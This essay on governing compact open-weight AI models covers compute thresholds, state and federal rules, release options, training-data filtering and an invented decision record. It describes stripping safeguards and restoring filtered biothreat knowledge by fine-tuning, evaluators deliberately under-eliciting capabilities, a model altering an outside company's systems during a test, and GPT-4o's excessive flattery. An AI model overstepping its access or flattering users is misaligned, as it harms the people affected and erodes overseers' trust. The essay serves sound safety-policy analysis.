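California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets thresholds for both training compute and developer revenue. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The example model was trained with about one-fifteenth of the threshold compute, so the law would not cover it even if one of the largest companies had made it.

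New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it added models distilled from a frontier model if the computing costs exceeded $5 million. Such a clause could cover a small model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. A developer with a distilled model should therefore check how the amended text and Illinois' SB 315 treat distillation.

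Congress could still override some of these laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws less strict than it.

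### The federal review and open-weight models

The newest federal trigger is a capability test. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking skill (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The review is voluntary, and the order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

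The order's text doesn't exclude open-weight models, but the officials who worked out the details apparently did. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) bases its account of the exemption on three unnamed people. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays US press reports, says that the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

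The White House finalised the framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign that the exemption had ended. The government tests some open-weight models in other ways, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But the review is about hacking, so even without the exemption it wouldn't cover the example model's score on pathogen questions.

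MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the exemption makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing its weights should excuse the new model from the scrutiny the old one would get.

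Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so reviewers should test what the model can do without them. This is a better answer to the objection that reviewing safeguards is pointless than MacCarthy's reply that people can also strip them from closed models, for example by fine-tuning. MacCarthy's reply is weak because a company that hosts its own model can detect misuse and cut off access.

Another objection is that a government can't ban weights already on the internet. MacCarthy points out that the government can act against the companies that host the files and rent out processors, which would force a banned model out of open circulation. This would work best against very large models. Someone with a 15 GB copy of the example model and a consumer graphics card can run it without either kind of company, so a review of a compact model has to come before its release.

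Two members of Congress want to make the review mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. The bill would give the NSA 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to test whether covered models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Its effect on small models would depend on which models count as covered.

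For now, the other federal commitments are voluntary too. The White House accord of September 2026 applies to companies instead of models, so it doesn't cover a start-up that hasn't signed. Its six signatories include Meta and OpenAI, which both publish weights. They agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and to accept outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they gave themselves until the end of the year to hire an external auditor.

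### Does compute still track risk?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the company that supplies the processors can verify it without learning proprietary details about the model. A compute threshold is hard to evade because using less compute normally produces a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and they don't think it should determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

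Heim and Koessler's paper is partly a reply to Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They respond that she pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for. A threshold that only decides which models get a closer look can be useful even if it misclassifies many of them.

This is a good defence when the threshold catches harmless models, because testing them does little damage beyond wasting some money, but a poor one when it misses dangerous models, which may get no further review. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warned that thresholds would miss small, open models in this way.

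A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods become more efficient. Kembery cites research in which the compute needed for a given level of language ability halved about every 8.4 months. At that rate, the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026 would bring about 4.5 halvings, a 23-fold reduction. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4.3 × 10²⁴ in December 2026, which is less than the example model used.

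The estimate is very uncertain. The research gave a range of 5.3 to 13 months for each halving. At the slow end, the same ability would still take 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the example model's total. The rate also describes general language ability, and the rate for dangerous skills may differ. But the estimate supports Hooker's point that a number written into law in 2023 can mean something quite different three years later.

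Another difficulty is that further training after the main run can improve a model. GLM-5.3, for instance, improved on GLM-5.2 through further training of the same base model. Heim and Koessler would leave this training out of the count, partly because it usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements of this kind can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If the example model gained that much, it would perform like a model trained with between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Counting the extra training wouldn't solve the problem, because it adds so little to the total.

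Regulators could lower the threshold, and the AI Act requires the Commission to update it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. A threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ would catch the dense version of the example model. To also catch the version with 3 billion active parameters, the threshold would have to be below 6.5 × 10²³, which a developer could reach for about $900,000 at the same invented prices. Heim and Koessler warn that even a fixed threshold covers more small developers as training gets cheaper, which is a reason to raise it. No single threshold can spare most small developers and also catch the few compact models that matter.

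### Other ways to choose models

A capability test is the most direct alternative. The example model scored 61% on the pathogen questions, so it would cross a 50% threshold whatever its training compute. Heim and Koessler reject such tests as a first filter because they are harder to run and come too late. The delay is less serious for open-weight models, because publishing the weights is the irreversible step and a developer can test the finished model before then. But a developer who wants a low score can get one by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities, so a regulator would have to specify how to run the test.

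A regulator could also combine compute and capability tests. Anyone planning to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10²³ operations would have to run a few written tests of dangerous skills, with the model's refusals removed. Only models that scored well would need a full assessment. This rule would cover many developers, since 10²³ operations cost only about $140,000 at the same prices, but written tests are cheap and Meta already reports several for Muse Glimmer.

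A developer's revenue and spending indicate whether it can afford a thorough assessment much better than they indicate whether its model needs one. A start-up with no revenue could raise the $9 million needed to repeat the example model's training.

The number of users is a better guide to harms that grow with ordinary use, such as errors that affect millions of people. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's research centre, examines this measure. User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attacks, because a single user may be enough. Developers of open-weight models also can't count the people who run copies.

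Officials who designate models case by case can consider all these factors, along with test results and the tools a model can use. But they have to notice the right model in time, which is difficult when many developers can train a small one. Designation after release can still impose duties on the developer, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

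## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

The developer of the example model has tested it, compared it with rival models and checked the law, but still has to choose how much access to give.

### The options

| Option | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Very little, since users can remove refusals | All later control |
| Release after filtering the training data | Misuse that relies on what the model remembers | A new training run and some harmless knowledge |
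| Vetted testers first | Dangers that the developer's own tests missed | Weeks or months, and the risk of a leak |
| Hosted access only | Misuse that the developer can detect and stop | Offline use, privacy and much research |
| Delay | Harm that defenders can prepare for in time | The benefits during the delay |
| No release | Nearly all outside misuse, unless someone steals the weights | All the public benefits |

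A full release is the most useful option. People who only want to prompt a model can use a hosted one, but *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, identifies two kinds of research that mostly require the weights: fine-tuning a model for a particular task and examining its internal workings. Companies that host closed models usually allow only limited forms of both. Some products also need responses faster than a distant server can provide them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the examples of electric vehicles and search-and-rescue drones.

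Licence terms add little protection to a full release because, as NTIA notes, restrictions on use are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

A developer can correct a mistake in a model it hosts. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies if it had found a similar problem.

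A developer can also give vetted testers access before everyone else. Sending them the weights is risky because a 15 GB file is easy to copy, and a single leaked copy turns the trial into a full release. It's safer to let testers prompt and fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would normally not restrict the fine-tuning data, because it wants to see what people would do with the open model. Technical compromises, such as keeping part of the model on a server, are less promising. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part. Methods that let people run an encrypted model work in practice only up to tens of millions of parameters, and the example model is about a thousand times too large.

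According to RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026), OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, partly because it feared a flood of spam and offensive text, and published the weights nine months later. A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to test the model or prepare defenses. Two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3, may be enough to repair some software flaws but not to develop a vaccine. NTIA quotes an estimate that research during a staged release can take weeks, months or sometimes years.

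### Why an irreversible choice needs a margin

A developer can still release a model after a delay, but it can't take back the weights once it has published them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and that two more months of testing would have a 90% chance of detecting the danger. Testing first would cut the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 10% to 1%.

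Let H be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and B the benefit of having a harmless one two months earlier. Ignoring false alarms, waiting avoids an expected harm of 0.09 × H and gives up an expected benefit of 0.9 × B, so waiting is worthwhile if H is more than ten times B. That is probably true if the harm is thousands of deaths. But if the chance of danger were only 0.1%, H would have to be about 1,100 times B, so the same reasoning doesn't justify endless testing of a model that is almost certainly harmless.

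The developer also has to allow for improvements after release. Most research on tampering has focused on fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, such as merging it with another model or removing some of its parameters. Users will also have better tools in a year than the assessor has today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of a further risk, that misusers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe directly because their providers monitor and control access.

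One way to build these uncertainties into the decision is to release the weights only if

score + margin of error + allowance for later improvement < threshold

The score is the highest that evaluators achieved after altering the model. The developer can use an older open model to estimate how much to allow for future improvements in methods. If a small model from two years ago scores 12% on a test with the tools and training methods of its time and 22% with today's, the developer could allow 10 percentage points. This is a rough guide, because future methods may add more than past ones did. Testing several old models would give a better estimate than testing one.

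Training a model to resist tampering is not a good reason to reduce the allowance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* shows through several case studies that such defences are very difficult to test and can easily seem more durable than they are. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimates that current techniques withstand a few dozen, or perhaps a couple of hundred, steps of hostile fine-tuning.

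### What developers publish about their small models

Few developers test their open models this thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for risks that tests designed for closed models miss. They examined 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the review to support its statement that developers seldom test open models under malicious fine-tuning.

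Casper and colleagues did a similar check on named models. In October 2025, they took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the technical report for each one's most popular model of that year. Eight of the ten model families include compact models:

| Family | Developer | Filtering or selecting data for safety | Tests after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
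| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten reports mentioned a staged release or training to resist tampering. The developers may have done more than they reported, and the table measures how much they wrote, not how good the work was. Some of the passages on data concern later safety training rather than the pretraining text. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published separate models that filter harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the main model can run it without the filter.

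Public reporting of safety tests has improved somewhat, at least at Meta. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues criticised the company for publishing its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta has since published dangerous-capability results for CWM and Muse Glimmer. Outsiders can learn more about these models than they could about Gemma 3 or Qwen3 at release, but they still can't tell how much dangerous capability a determined misuser could get from them.

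### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, users can't recover it simply by removing refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The only important difference between the models was how much text related to biological threats the researchers had removed from the training data.

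Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed at once.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the others and decided which to remove.

The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. In the last part of training, which used higher-quality text, the stricter filter removed 9.4% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 5.0%. So the classifier kept almost half of the flagged documents, many of which were probably ordinary biology.

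The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model doesn't see the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and the researchers found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

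They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best of those post-training methods, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

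This is strong evidence that filtering is better than trying to remove knowledge afterwards, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a well-funded misuser. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which comes to $68 at the invented price of $2 per processor-hour. The million-dollar budget considered earlier would pay for training the example model on 4 trillion tokens, about 13,000 times as many as the attack used. A misuser with that budget might run out of suitable text before running out of money, but Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

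The study's models were also far weaker than the example model, which used about 285 times as much training compute. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Results are less encouraging for models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the knowledge that developers had filtered out.

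Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information, as Tse and colleagues warned. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made them fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the tested defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

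O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. This is true of simple facts, but a novice may need the model to apply the paper to a failed experiment. A model that knows nothing about a field may also be worse at finding the right paper, as human non-experts are. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

The classifier's work depends on the amount of text, so filtering the example model's data before training would have cost about $17,000 at the prices used earlier, if the classifier had to read the same share of documents. To filter the data now, the developer would have to train the model again, for about $9 million. Anyone planning an open release should therefore decide before training starts whether to filter the data.

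### Why filtering is harder in cybersecurity

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best when it removes an entire scientific field, and less well for niche topics or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it can limit a model's ability to hack, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model has to recognise a flaw to repair it, and a public note explaining a repair often explains the flaw too. If a developer removed all such text, the model might write less secure code.

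Hacking also depends heavily on general coding skill, which no developer of a coding model would want to remove. When Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, the model became only modestly worse at a security test. Someone who wanted to misuse a model could also teach it some of the missing skills without that data, by training it on hacking challenges that a program can mark automatically. If a model's main danger is hacking, delaying its release so that defenders can use it first may therefore achieve more than filtering its training data.

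### The dispute over open weights

Developers disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open weights published on 24 July 2026. They argue that open models help defenders, let small organisations build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and prevent customers from being locked into one supplier. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

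The letter's signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when the harm starts small and people can stop it, but it is a poor rule for a biological attack, because the weights would already be widely copied by the time anyone had demonstrated the harm. Many signatories also sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from open models. But the letter endorses rigorous testing, so it is compatible with withholding a particular model that does badly on those tests.

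NTIA's 2024 *Recommendations* took a more cautious position, finding too little evidence either to restrict open weights then or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act if a threshold is crossed. NTIA also recognised that restrictions work best before a dangerous ability appears in any open model, so it proposed monitoring closed models for early warning. It called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway".

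There is more time to prepare for the risks of compact models than for those of large ones, so the advice to monitor them has some merit. But monitoring only helps if someone is ready to act. NTIA said in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and the current federal review reportedly excludes open models.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank is worried about Chinese dominance, since Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The independent evaluation is the most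 useful part of the proposal, but the schedule could weaken it by putting evaluators under pressure to finish on time and pass the model.

Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, who would release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks, and restrict or withhold them otherwise. They argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open models are safe. But no test can prove a model harmless, so a strict reading of their rule would keep even weak models closed.

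These positions lead to different decisions about the example model's 61%. Nobody has shown that the model causes harm, which would favour release under the signatories' standard. Nobody has shown that its risks are manageable either, so Özcan and colleagues would hold it back. A reasonable compromise is to let the burden of proof depend on how close the model is to the threshold. If its best result is far below the threshold, those who want to restrict it should explain why. If the margin of error or the allowance for later improvement reaches the threshold, the developer should produce better evidence before publishing anything.

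### A decision record for the example model

A decision record sets out the evidence and the decision rule, so that others can check whether the developer followed the rule. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is a useful precedent. Besides checking whether fine-tuning could raise the model to High capability, OpenAI asked whether its release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model, without fine-tuning, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss (model card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*).

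Here is a record for the example model. All the results are invented.

| Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feared harm | A novice makes a known biological agent |
| Pathogen questions | 30% as released, 61% after further training with a browser; a biologist with a search engine scores 30% |
| Other compact models, tested the same way | Best current rival 55%, best of two years ago 35% |
| Software flaws | 13 of 20 found when shown the function, none of 20 in the whole program |
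| Law | 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's line for systemic risk unless a teacher model's training counts |
| Still unknown | Whether the model can work out why a novice's experiment failed |

A developer that had set its threshold at 50% on the pathogen questions would have to stop here. But real compact models already beat experts on written tests like this one, and those scores don't show that the models can guide a novice through the laboratory work. The developer therefore adds a harder test, with 200 unpublished accounts of failed experiments and no answer options. Before running it, the developer sets the threshold at 40%, the median expert's score, and allows 10 points for later improvement. Evaluators then test the altered model with its browser.

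The developer will publish the weights if the score plus the margin of error and the allowance is below 40%. It will rule out an open release if the score minus the margin of error is above 40%. Otherwise, it will do more testing.

| Score | With margin and allowance | Decision | Result that would change it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 38% | Release the weights | A score above 24% from a better-altered version | An outside team that specialises in fine-tuning |
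| 33% | 50% | More testing, with hosted access only | A trial showing whether novices do better with the model | A biosecurity organisation that publishes its plan first |
| 48% | 65% | No open release | A score of 24% or less on new questions, if the first set had leaked | A second group of biologists, who write the new questions |

The trial in the middle row could change the decision in either direction. It should use harmless laboratory work that about 40% of novices can finish with only the internet. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 14 percentage points. The developer should decide in advance how large an improvement it could accept, and recruit more people if that is less than 14 points.

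No reviewer's pay should depend on the launch, and reviewers should be free to publish without the developer's approval. METR did not have that freedom when it reviewed OpenAI's study. The developer also needs a separate check on hacking, even after a score of 22%. An institute such as AISI or CAISI could connect the model to a scanner like Fort's and let it search whole programs. If the model found a serious flaw and built a working attack, the developer should postpone the release, give defenders access first and repeat the cyber tests.
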